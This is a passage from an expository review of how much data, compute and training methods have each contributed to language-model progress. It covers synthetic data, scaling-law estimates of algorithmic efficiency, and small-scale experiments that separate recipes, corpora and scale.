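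The compute-equivalent gain from filtering therefore tends to shrink as models grow. This matters for dividing credit among data, computing power and methods, because most measurements of the gain come from small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured large gains from newer corpora in small models, but they caution that the gains may be smaller in larger ones.

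### Text written by models

Models can also write training text, known as synthetic data. In 2024 OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day, or more than 36 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues considered synthetic data one of the most promising ways around the shortage, but described the evidence as mixed. Synthetic data had worked well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results. But when researchers repeatedly trained models on the output of earlier models, the models' text became increasingly uniform and unrealistic.

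Microsoft's Phi models were an early success. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained phi-1, a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters, on about 6 billion tokens of filtered code and web text and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It solved 50.6 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters, solved 33.6 percent with more than 200 times as much training compute. However, StarCoder was also trained on dozens of other programming languages, and phi-1's training exercises closely resembled the test.

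Rephrasing depends less on what the writing model knows, because the facts come mostly from a real web page. A developer gives the model the page and asks it to rewrite the content, for example in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers. Clearer wording can make a poorly written page usable, and a good page can appear in several versions instead of being repeated word for word.

The chipmaker Nvidia used rephrasing to build the corpus in *Nemotron-CC* (2024), which contains 4.4 trillion tokens of web text and 1.9 trillion of synthetic text. Models with 8 billion parameters scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU when trained on a trillion tokens from its highest-quality part than when trained on a trillion from DataComp-LM's corpus. Nvidia had also changed the classifiers and relaxed the filtering rules, so rephrasing accounts for only part of the gain. DatologyAI, which sells data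 curation, reported in 2025 that models learned up to 7.7 times faster from its rephrased corpus, BeyondWeb, than from ordinary web text.

By 2026 synthetic text made up a large part of several corpora. DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for Arcee's model Trinity Large, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model for which little good Korean text was available. Its developers generated 4.5 trillion of the model's 19.7 trillion training tokens, and the synthetic share rose to 64 percent late in training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, many of them worked solutions to problems. Its developers left most of this text unchecked because strict checking would have made it less varied, and they considered lack of variety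 the greater danger. Developers are warier of model-written text found on the web. DeepSeek's developers filtered automatically generated pages out of the corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

Synthetic data, like DistilBERT, complicates the accounting because it carries over compute spent on another model. According to *KORMo* (2025), a model with 12 billion parameters generated Nemotron-CC's synthetic text. At two operations per parameter per token, generating 1.9 trillion tokens took about 4.6 × 10²² operations, and reading source pages of the same length would have taken as many again. Together, the two steps take about as much compute as training a model with 8 billion parameters on the generated text. This total excludes the compute used to train the generating model. If that model is much stronger than the one trained on its text, the method amounts to a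 form of distillation.

The objection is weaker when many developers use the same text. About 70 percent of the 12.5 trillion tokens used to train the model in *Motif 3* (2026) came from Nvidia's public Nemotron datasets, which mix filtered and synthetic text. The training budget of such a model doesn't include the computation Nvidia used to prepare the data, so the effect of that computation looks like a gain from better data.

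## Statistical estimates of how much methods have contributed, 2020–2025

An experiment with a new filter or network design measures one improvement at a time. To estimate the combined effect of many years of improvements, researchers compare how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same performance. With enough comparisons, they can estimate a yearly rate of software progress without repeating the old training runs.

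### From image recognition to language

Hernandez and Brown developed the idea on image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their baseline was AlexNet, the network that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012. They trained later networks themselves until each matched AlexNet's accuracy on a standard collection of photographs. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Chips improving at the traditional pace, doubling every two years, would have brought an 11-fold gain over the same period.

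The 44-fold figure depends on some arbitrary details. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the photographs, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated the contributions by fitting a formula to published results instead of training models. For image classification, they attributed about 45 percent of the progress to compute, 45 percent to better algorithms and 10 percent to more data, according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*.

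### Effective parameters and effective data

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to text in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and ran some of the evaluations themselves. They could use about 230 models, published between 2012 and 2023, for which they knew the date, the number of parameters, the amount of training text, and the perplexity on one of three standard test texts.

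Later models had better methods, but they also had more parameters and more text. To separate these effects, Ho and colleagues started from Chinchilla's formula for the loss and let each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed:

L = E + A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β, where

N_eff = N × e^(a × t) and D_eff = D × e^(b × t).

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the yearly rates at which software makes better use of parameters and text. If a is 0.3, a model with 100 million parameters built two years after the reference date performs like one with 182 million built at that date. Because compute is roughly 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate a + b. If effective parameters double every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute doubles every 8 months.

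Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants of the formula and compared how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Their main conclusion was that the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The exact figure changed between the preprint and the version they presented at the NeurIPS conference.

| Version | Formula | Halving time in months | Interval | Yearly fall in compute |
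|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Preferred | 8.4 | 4.5–14.3 (95%) | 2.7-fold |
| Preprint | Ten best, pooled | 7.8 | 1.5–17.6 (95%) | 2.9-fold |
| Conference | Preferred | 6.1 | 3.3–11.3 (90%) | 3.9-fold |
| Conference | All selected, pooled | 7.5 | 1.7–22.5 (90% or 95%; the paper gives both) | 3.0-fold |

The pooled intervals are wider because they include uncertainty about which formula is right. A later recalculation with updated data gave a range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

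Small differences in the halving time compound into large differences over nine years. With a halving time of 7.5 months, software made compute about 22,000 times more effective between 2014 and 2023, the total that Ho and colleagues report. With 8.4 months, the total would be about 7,400 times. The two ends of the preprint's preferred interval give totals of about 190 and 17 million times.

Nobody has directly observed a 22,000-fold gain. The largest gains in the data were below 10,000-fold, though few people in 2014 trained models large enough to allow such a comparison. Ho and colleagues also ran a simpler check, looking for later models that matched two older ones. In the conference version, the compute requirement halved about every 12 months in one case and every 17 in the other, noticeably slower than the main estimate. They put little weight on this check because it rests on few models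 and depends on the choice of older model.

To estimate the Transformer's contribution, they added a term that lowers the loss of every Transformer by the same percentage. In the conference version, the Transformer's estimated compute-equivalent gain is 9.6, with a 90 percent interval of 4.3 to 34.5. This gain equals almost two years of software progress at the average rate. The true value may be higher, since they did not control for context length, and recurrent networks fall further behind on long texts. The estimate also excludes the Transformer's role in making it practical to use so much more computing power.

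### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Training compute itself grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023, so it contributed more than software even if the 22,000-fold estimate is right. To divide the credit for the improvement between particular models, Ho and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition, averaging each factor's contribution over all possible orders. Take an invented example with these perplexities:

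| | Old methods | New methods |
|---|---|---|
| Little compute | 100 | 80 |
| Much compute | 50 | 35 |

If the new methods are added first, they lower perplexity by 20 and compute lowers it by another 45. If compute is added first, it lowers perplexity by 50 and the methods lower it by another 15. The average across the two orders is 17.5 for methods and 47.5 for compute, so methods get 27 percent of the credit and compute gets 73 percent.

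Nobody has trained a network of GPT-3's size with the methods of 2012, so Ho and colleagues used their formula to predict the missing perplexities. Any error in the formula therefore carries over into the shares. The conference version gives these, in percent:

| Comparison | Larger models | More text | Better use of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 17 | 40 | 44 |
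| Recurrent network (2012) to Transformer (2018) | 48 | 21 | 32 |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 50 | 26 | 24 |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-3 | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 | 57 | 38 | 5 |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 63 | 30 | 7 |

The table omits the contribution of better use of parameters, which was almost always estimated at zero. Overall, Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95 percent of the improvement to scaling and 5–40 percent to algorithms. The scaling share includes both extra text and extra parameters, although people often quote it as the contribution of compute. In these six comparisons, more text alone accounts for a fifth to two fifths of the improvement.

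Methods account for a smaller share of progress in the later comparisons. Ho and colleagues attribute this mainly to faster growth in spending on compute, since they found no sign that software progress slowed after the Transformer. The share also depends on which models are compared, because the formula counts only one year of software progress between two models published a year apart, while one can be many times larger than the other.

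### Assumptions behind the estimate

The formula gives all laboratories the same quality of software at a given date, which is clearly false. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this could distort the result. Laboratories can test their methods in small experiments before they decide how much text and compute to use, so the quality of their methods affects the size of their models. If laboratories with good methods also use the most text, some of the methods' effect is wrongly attributed to the text, and the estimated rate of software progress is too low. The estimate is too high if good methods let laboratories use less text.

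Whitfill suspects that the estimate is too high because the fitted value of β, the exponent that sets how much extra text helps, is too low. Experiments that hold methods fixed give a β of about 0.37, but the fit gives about 0.04, which would mean that more text hardly helped. The logarithmic growth rate of effective data is the yearly improvement in the fit divided by β, so if β is nine times too small, this rate is nine times too large. The preprint's figures imply that effective data grows about 2.5-fold a year, and dividing the logarithmic rate by nine reduces that growth to about 10 percent a year.

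Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the exponents may differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues note that about 80 percent of their models with known compute fall in a range where the competing scaling laws have similar slopes, which makes the exponents hard to estimate. Whitfill also ran simulations with the real dates and corpus sizes and a true rate of 45 percent a year. The fit estimated 16.5 percent when the correlation between better methods and larger corpora was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much laboratories differ, which nobody knows.

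A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher models from 2021 matched two open model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, while using roughly a tenth of the compute. The older models had the better software, contrary to the formula. The commenter attributed this to better algorithms, but Byrnes replied that Gopher's corpus contained about 20 times as much text from books.

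The fit can't settle that kind of dispute either. The preprint's central estimates imply that effective data doubled about every 9 months and effective parameters only about every 12 years. These estimates don't show that better text was responsible for most of the progress, because neither rate is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own, though their combined effect is. Effective data also rises in the same way whether developers clean the text or find a method that learns more from each token.

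Another assumption is that a method brings the same gain at every scale, but Ho and colleagues' own calculations contradict this. Dividing compute between parameters and text according to Chinchilla instead of Kaplan gives a 1.75-fold gain for a model the size of GPT-2, but a fourfold gain for one the size of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

Byrnes explains how a single method whose advantage grows with scale can look like a stream of new ones. Suppose the Transformer is 10 times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 100 times as efficient at the scale of 2025, and that nobody improves anything in between. Software measured against the LSTM would still seem to have improved tenfold over seven years, or about 40 percent a year. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that this effect explains much of the 22,000-fold total gain in efficiency.

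Methods improved as scale increased, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate in practice. A statistical fit could in principle separate them, because the data include small and large models from the same years. Ho and colleagues tried versions of the formula in which the exponents change over time, and these predicted the data almost as well as their preferred version, so the record of past models is compatible with both accounts.

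### Estimates from test scores

Unlike perplexity, test scores include the gains from post-training, but a test stops being informative once models answer nearly every question, often within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale:

score = σ(s × (ability − difficulty)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and s sets how steeply a test's scores rise with ability. A model scores 50 percent when its ability equals the test's difficulty. Two models that never took the same test are still comparable if other models took both of their tests.

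They then described each model's ability as

ability = k × ln(compute) + q,

where q is the quality of its software. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within a generation have the same recipe but different amounts of compute. The average k was 0.168, and among the most capable models q rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same rise from compute alone would take e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, times as much each year.

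The estimate depends heavily on k. Values of k from the first two Llama generations imply software progress of 5-fold and 4-fold a year, but the value from Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold, because extra compute improved its scores less and more of the overall progress is therefore attributed to software. The method also assumes that k stays the same as software improves, which excludes methods whose benefits depend on scale.

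Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied similar reasoning to the time horizon, a measure from METR, which evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. It had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Whitfill and colleagues measured how the horizon grows with compute among models with the same recipe. Using their model of progress, they then estimated a rate for software of about 3.5-fold a year.

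Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used a simpler method. For each of several scores on an index of ten tests, Scher listed the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a trend line to them. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year according to the median trend, and about 60-fold according to a weighted average. Two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba are consistent with this trend. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute.

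The individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest began with xAI's Grok 3, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with much less compute. Software did not improve by an order of magnitude in that week. In a more extreme case from Epoch AI, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 after about a month with a fifth of the compute, which works out to 5¹², or 244 million-fold, a year. Scher's result holds up fairly well when single models are removed, but picking the model with the least compute at each score also tends to pick models with underestimated compute.

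The table compares the estimates for language models. Some of the ranges are statistical intervals, others show how results varied within a study, and the last two rows are personal judgments.

| Source | Method | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Scaling law fitted to perplexities | 3-fold | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon and compute | 3.5-fold | 2–40 |
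| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined scale of 38 tests | 6-fold | 1–50 |
| Scher, results | Least compute for each test score | 16- to 60-fold | 2–30,000 |
| Scher, overall view | Judgment | 20-fold | 2–200 (80%) |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho, February 2026) | Judgment | 10-fold | 2–50 (80%) |

The higher figures partly reflect more recent models and gains from post-training, including reasoning training. But developers publish little about how much compute they use for post-training. Scher's figures generally leave it out, assuming it was less than a tenth of pretraining compute for most of the models. When a developer uses a lot of it, as xAI did with Grok 4, leaving it out makes the model look more efficient than it was. Models that reason at length also use much more compute for each answer, which training compute does not include. Some developers may also tune their models to well-known tests,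 which would make progress on the tests faster than progress on real work.

Ho tested the guess of 10-fold a year against two pairs of models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used the same training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, which suggests a rate of 2- to 5-fold a year. At 10-fold a year, software would have improved about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two designs are not very different. Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could explain such a gain, and suspects that better data and methods whose value grows with scale also contributed.

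### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Scher's figures measure the catch-up rate, which is how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls. People who ask how fast AI is improving usually have in mind the frontier rate, which is how fast software improvements raise the best capability a developer can reach with a given amount of compute.

Suppose one laboratory uses 10²⁵ operations to reach a new level of performance, and a year later another reaches it with 10²⁴. The catch-up rate is 10-fold a year. But if the second laboratory trained its model on text generated by the first one's model, its success depended on a stronger model that already existed. The first laboratory couldn't use the same technique to build, with another 10²⁵ operations, a model that would previously have taken 10²⁶, because it has no stronger model to learn from. Followers also know that the goal is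 achievable, and may know some of the methods.

For these reasons catch-up is probably faster, but nobody can be sure by how much. Measuring the frontier rate requires knowing how an old training recipe would have performed with far more compute than anyone gave it. If extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, matching even a modest software gain there could take a very large multiple of the compute.

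The estimates differ in how they treat distillation. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models known to be distilled because they wanted to relate ability to the compute used in the final training run. Scher kept them because, in practice, developers who are catching up do learn from existing models. Each choice suits its question, but excluding all distilled models is impossible because developers often don't disclose distillation.

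### What the yearly rates count as progress

Byrnes also objects more broadly that people quote similar yearly rates as though they confirmed one another, when the rates measure different things. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that software progress was about 4-fold a year, close to the estimates based on perplexity. But his description included ways of running models more efficiently on chips, which don't reduce the number of operations.

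Gains from using chips more fully can be counted twice. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, and finds that coordinating them cuts the figure to 40 percent. Its engineers then bring it back to 60. This makes the chips 1.5 times as productive, but an estimate that counted the new chips at 60 percent already includes the gain. Published figures suggest that engineering work to raise utilization mostly keeps pace with growing clusters. One large training run from 2019 used 30 percent of peak capacity, and several from 2022 to 2025 used between about 38 and 55 percent.

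Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla's way of dividing compute, improvements to the core learning method have brought less than a 10-fold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. The estimate is rough, and Byrnes claims no expertise in training language models. It excludes methods for handling long contexts, which Byrnes considers important but cannot quantify, and post-training methods that give models new abilities. Critics replied that the experiments behind it tested only a few changes, while recent Chinese models alone use many others. One of these, the Muon optimizer, may provide a twofold gain.

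As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The cost therefore fell 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months, which is close to the well-known figure for algorithmic progress. Byrnes suggests that the fall could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from more efficient use of the chips and 8 from better data. These factors are guesses chosen to multiply to 600, but they show that a halving time of nine months is compatible with learning methods that improve by only about 26 percent a year.

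## Experiments that vary methods, data and scale separately, 2025–2026

Researchers could not determine from past models where software progress had come from, so in 2025 several groups began training models themselves. Most had little money for computing, so their models are tiny compared with commercial ones, and much of the dispute is about what can be learned about large models from tiny ones.

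### Methods that need large amounts of compute

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divided methods into compute-independent and compute-dependent ones. Compute-independent methods bring similar gains in small and large models, while compute-dependent methods bring large gains in large models but help small ones little or even harm them. They estimated compute-equivalent gains for seven well-known methods, mostly from figures in the original papers.

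| Method | What it does | Estimated gain | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Replaces recurrence with attention | 20–50 | Dependent |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only part of the network for each token | 7–11 | Dependent |
| Sparse attention | Compares each token with only some earlier tokens | 4.8–7 | Dependent |
| Multi-query attention | Shares keys and values to save memory | 1 | Dependent |
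| Rotary encoding | Marks positions by rotating queries and keys | 1.7 | Independent |
| Layer normalization | Rescales the numbers between layers | 1.67 | Independent |
| FlashAttention | Arranges the attention calculation to suit GPU memory | 1 (but 2–4 times faster) | Independent |

These estimates are rough. The range for the Transformer is based on translation results from 2017 and compares it with several ConvS2S networks combined, which used far more operations than any single network. Against the best single network, the same results give a gain of a factor of only 5 or 6, though the Transformers also scored higher. The upper figure for mixture of experts is based on the GPU hours used for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which differ in their training text and much else.

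Sanderson and colleagues then tested most of the methods on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and about 110 million parameters. They trained each version for 50,000 steps and compared how many steps the modified and unmodified models needed to reach the same loss.

| Method | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
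| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two compute-dependent methods made the smaller model less efficient but did little harm to the larger one, as the team had predicted. But the gains from the supposedly compute-independent methods also changed, and their combined gain fell by almost half. Two model sizes, about a factor of two apart, aren't enough to tell whether that decline would continue. The published losses also conflict with the reported gains. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, compared with 3.542 for the unmodified model, so by the team's own definition the gain should have been above 1.

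Josephson (2025), a member of the team, estimates in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99 percent of the total gain from algorithms. But gains multiply, so it makes more sense to compare their logarithms, which count a 100-fold gain as twice a 10-fold gain rather than ten times as much. By that measure, compute-dependent methods account for between 86 and 89 percent of the gain, based on the estimates in the first table.

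### Small gains from changes since 2017

Gundlach and colleagues first posted a more systematic set of experiments in November 2025. They trained versions of a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, changing one component at a time, and measured how much compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
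| AdamW optimizer instead of SGD, the simplest standard one | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding instead of the original kind | 1.44 |
| Gated layers instead of ordinary ones | 1.17 |
| A simpler formula for rescaling | 1.09 |
| A different learning-rate schedule | Less than 1.05 |

No single change doubled efficiency. The team then built a "Retro Transformer" by reversing four kinds of change at once: the gated layers, the rescaling, the position encoding and the learning-rate schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern design would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro Transformer, but the team's fitted curves put it at only 1.33 times. Including the step from the LSTM to the Transformer raised the combined gain to the 7.9-fold mentioned earlier, compared with 21.7-fold if the separate gains multiplied.

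Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by comparing networks to cars. A Ford Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so testing it only in the modern car would overstate how much engines had improved. Similarly, putting one old component back into a modern network can do more damage than that component did in its original setting. The effect isn't universal, however. The three methods that Sanderson and colleagues combined gave a gain of 3.48 in the smaller model, close to the 3.65 predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

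### Two lines with different slopes

A 7.9-fold gain is a long way from the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated from historical models. To see whether scale could explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, all on text from C4. They subtracted an unavoidable loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results for each amount of compute:

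Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

On a graph with logarithmic scales, each of these formulas is a straight line whose slope is the exponent. The horizontal distance between the lines shows how many times more compute the LSTM needs to reach a given loss. If the lines were parallel, this distance would be the same everywhere, and a gain measured on small models would apply to large ones.

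These lines diverge because halving the loss above the floor takes about 1,700 times more compute for a Transformer and about 31,000 times more for an LSTM. Each halving therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 18. The advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3, which a Transformer reaches with around 10¹⁵ operations, and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. Extending the lines to the compute budgets of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold.

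Changes to the Transformer since 2017 shifted its scaling curve but barely changed the slope. The Retro Transformer's exponent was −0.089, close to the modern one's −0.093, and replacing the optimizer also changed the slope little. This helps to reconcile the parallel curves that Hestness and colleagues found among similar networks in 2017 with the different slopes that Tay and colleagues later found among very different ones.

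Chinchilla's division of compute between parameters and text also has a larger advantage over Kaplan's at larger scales. The team calculated this from Chinchilla's original formula, without training any models. By this calculation, the two divisions work about equally well at 10¹⁹ operations, but at 10²² Kaplan's wastes most of the compute. Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected errors in the formula, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

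### A total of 3,360-fold

Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the amount of compute they took as typical of notable models in 2023. They also added a twofold gain for mixture of experts, using a figure from other published work.

| Step | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's division of compute | 352 | 72% |
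| Kaplan's division to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and small changes since 2017 | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

On this account, two scale-dependent steps produced 88 percent of the gain. The total gain is about 2.1-fold a year, and the 22,000-fold estimate is 6.5 times as large as that total. The team suggests that better text, better rules for splitting text into tokens, many small improvements or errors in the slopes could explain the difference.

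Developers with little compute gained much less from these methods. At 10¹⁶ operations, the gain is only about 20-fold over roughly a decade, while chips that double in performance every two years improve 32-fold in ten years. The common claim that algorithms have improved much faster than hardware may therefore be true only for developers who train large models.

### Why the rate depends on the reference model

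Suppose that developers train the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with 4.1 times as much compute as the year before, the rate at which notable models' compute budgets grew. By Gundlach and colleagues' fits, its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63 percent a year, because the gap between the two widens with scale. Relative to a standard Transformer, it stays twice as efficient, so by this equally correct measure the rate of progress is zero.

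Byrnes had illustrated this problem with invented numbers, and these experiments measured the slopes. A yearly rate of software progress therefore means little without a reference model, and any part of it that comes from growing compute would end if compute stopped growing. This also matters for forecasts of automated AI research, though Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the result could support either side of that debate.

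### Extrapolating over five powers of ten

The main objection is that even the largest models in these experiments were far smaller than the ones the experiments are meant to explain. Epoch AI pointed out that the LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the result depends on extrapolating a line over five more orders of magnitude. The slopes may change over that range. The final experiments took only three days on eight GPUs, so a better-funded group could easily run larger ones.

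Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total depends on the slopes. When they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed and changed the difference between the slopes by 25 percent in either direction, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they fixed the other number in the fitted formula instead, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The Transformer and Chinchilla still accounted for most of the gain in every variation. In their abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, Gundlach and colleagues gave a total of 6,930-fold, twice the figure in the current version of the paper.

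The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. During training, corrections could travel back through only 32 tokens, while the Transformer's attention covered all 128 tokens of a passage. But such short passages hide the Transformer's advantage on long texts. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that little has been published on scaling LSTMs and that better settings might narrow the gap. The LSTM variants in *ParaRNN* stayed competitive with Transformers at much larger sizes, although their design differs from the plain LSTM of 2012. The Transformer's advantage therefore probably grows with scale, but the figure of 352 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

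Epoch AI noted in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, so scale-dependence can't explain all recent progress. Epoch AI considered better data a more plausible reason.

### The case for better data

In August 2025, Beren Millidge, a machine learning researcher, argued that a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really better data.

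Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba, has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, yet it performs far better. Millidge attributed nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training text, which was more plentiful and much closer to the tasks people test. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but people don't test models on those.

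Developers' spending suggests that they also consider data important. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply examples written or labeled by people, each had revenue of around $1 billion, apparently mostly from AI developers. Millidge made exceptions for methods such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but noted that this too depends on having the right training problems.

The comparison between Qwen3 and Llama 2 doesn't hold compute constant, because training on more text takes more compute. Millidge, who described the argument as based mainly on experience, proposed testing it directly. Researchers would train models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, using each recipe once on text from 2022 and once on text from 2025, with the same compute every time. Millidge expected the change in text to matter more than the change in recipe.

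### Seven recipes and seven corpora

Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public training recipe and a public corpus. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText, a roughly 9-billion-token reconstruction of GPT-2's corpus, to Ultra-FineWeb.

They trained models with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations, all with the same tokenizer and context length. For each combination and budget, they looked for the best division between parameters and tokens, so Chinchilla's improvement doesn't count toward either side. They compared the corpora by the average score on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. They couldn't use loss because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its training text. The table shows the compute-equivalent gains.

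| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain | Gain per year | Share in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer corpora | 12.0 | 1.51 | 66% |
| Newer recipes | 3.7 | 1.24 | 34% |
| The two gains multiplied | 44 | 1.88 | 100% |
| Both changes measured together | 15 | 1.57 | |

Patel and Han reported that data had brought 3.24 times as much gain as the models (12.0 divided by 3.7). On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the gain and recipes for one third.

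The last row of the table gives Patel and Han's direct comparison of the 2019 recipe on the 2019 corpus with the 2025 recipe on the 2025 corpus. The gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. This is only a third of the product of the separate gains, which makes it harder to divide credit between recipe and corpus. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined changes to the network. Patel and Han nevertheless considered the two kinds of gain mostly independent, because adding one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus explained 88 percent of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. That calculation used a single training run for each combination, and it could fit the scores well overall while missing an interaction between the newest recipe and the newest corpus.

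Both totals are small compared with the growth in compute budgets, which at 4.1-fold a year came to about 4,700-fold in six years. If the 44-fold gain applied to models of every size, then on a logarithmic scale compute would account for 69 percent of the combined growth, data for 20 percent and recipes for 11 percent. With the 15-fold gain, compute's share would be 76 percent. These shares are only a rough guide, because the gains were measured at budgets of 10¹⁹ operations or less, about 30,000 times smaller than GPT-3's.

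### Which tests, and at what size?

The choice of tests probably favors newer corpora, whose filters tend to select text suited to such tests, as DataComp-LM's classifier may have done. The Pile is newer than OpenWebText but scored much worse in this experiment. Patel and Han suggested that its medical papers, program code, patents and legal opinions helped little on these ten tests. The ranking could well be different on tests of programming or law. Part of the 12-fold gain therefore reflects how well the text fits these tests rather than a general improvement in quality. That part is still useful to a developer who cares about similar tasks.

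The advantage of filtered text also tends to shrink as models grow. Millidge's explanation is that models learn common patterns before rare ones. On ordinary web text, a model learns forum styles and celebrity gossip long before advanced mathematics. Filtering makes the useful patterns more common, so even a small model learns them. A large model has the capacity to learn both common and rare patterns, so it should depend less on filtering.

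The gains from recipes are uncertain too. Patel and Han had limited resources to tune each recipe, and only OLMo 2's came with recommended settings for small models. The recipe of GPT-NeoX, an open model, scored lower on the tests than GPT-2's at the largest budget despite a lower loss on held-out text, which suggests that the test scores were noisy.

Gundlach and colleagues had estimated a much smaller effect of data, threefold or less. They based this on the DataComp-LM experiments, in which most older web corpora were within a factor of three of each other at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations. Li and colleagues had claimed a gain of about tenfold for their own new corpus, and Ultra-FineWeb is even newer. Both estimates could be right, because they cover different corpora and different amounts of compute.

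Data may have contributed more than the 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000, because both totals are based on loss, while the benefits of better text appear mainly on tests. In an online discussion of the paper, Fogelson, a member of the team, said they did not claim that data must fill the gap, or that it explained improvements in capabilities more broadly.

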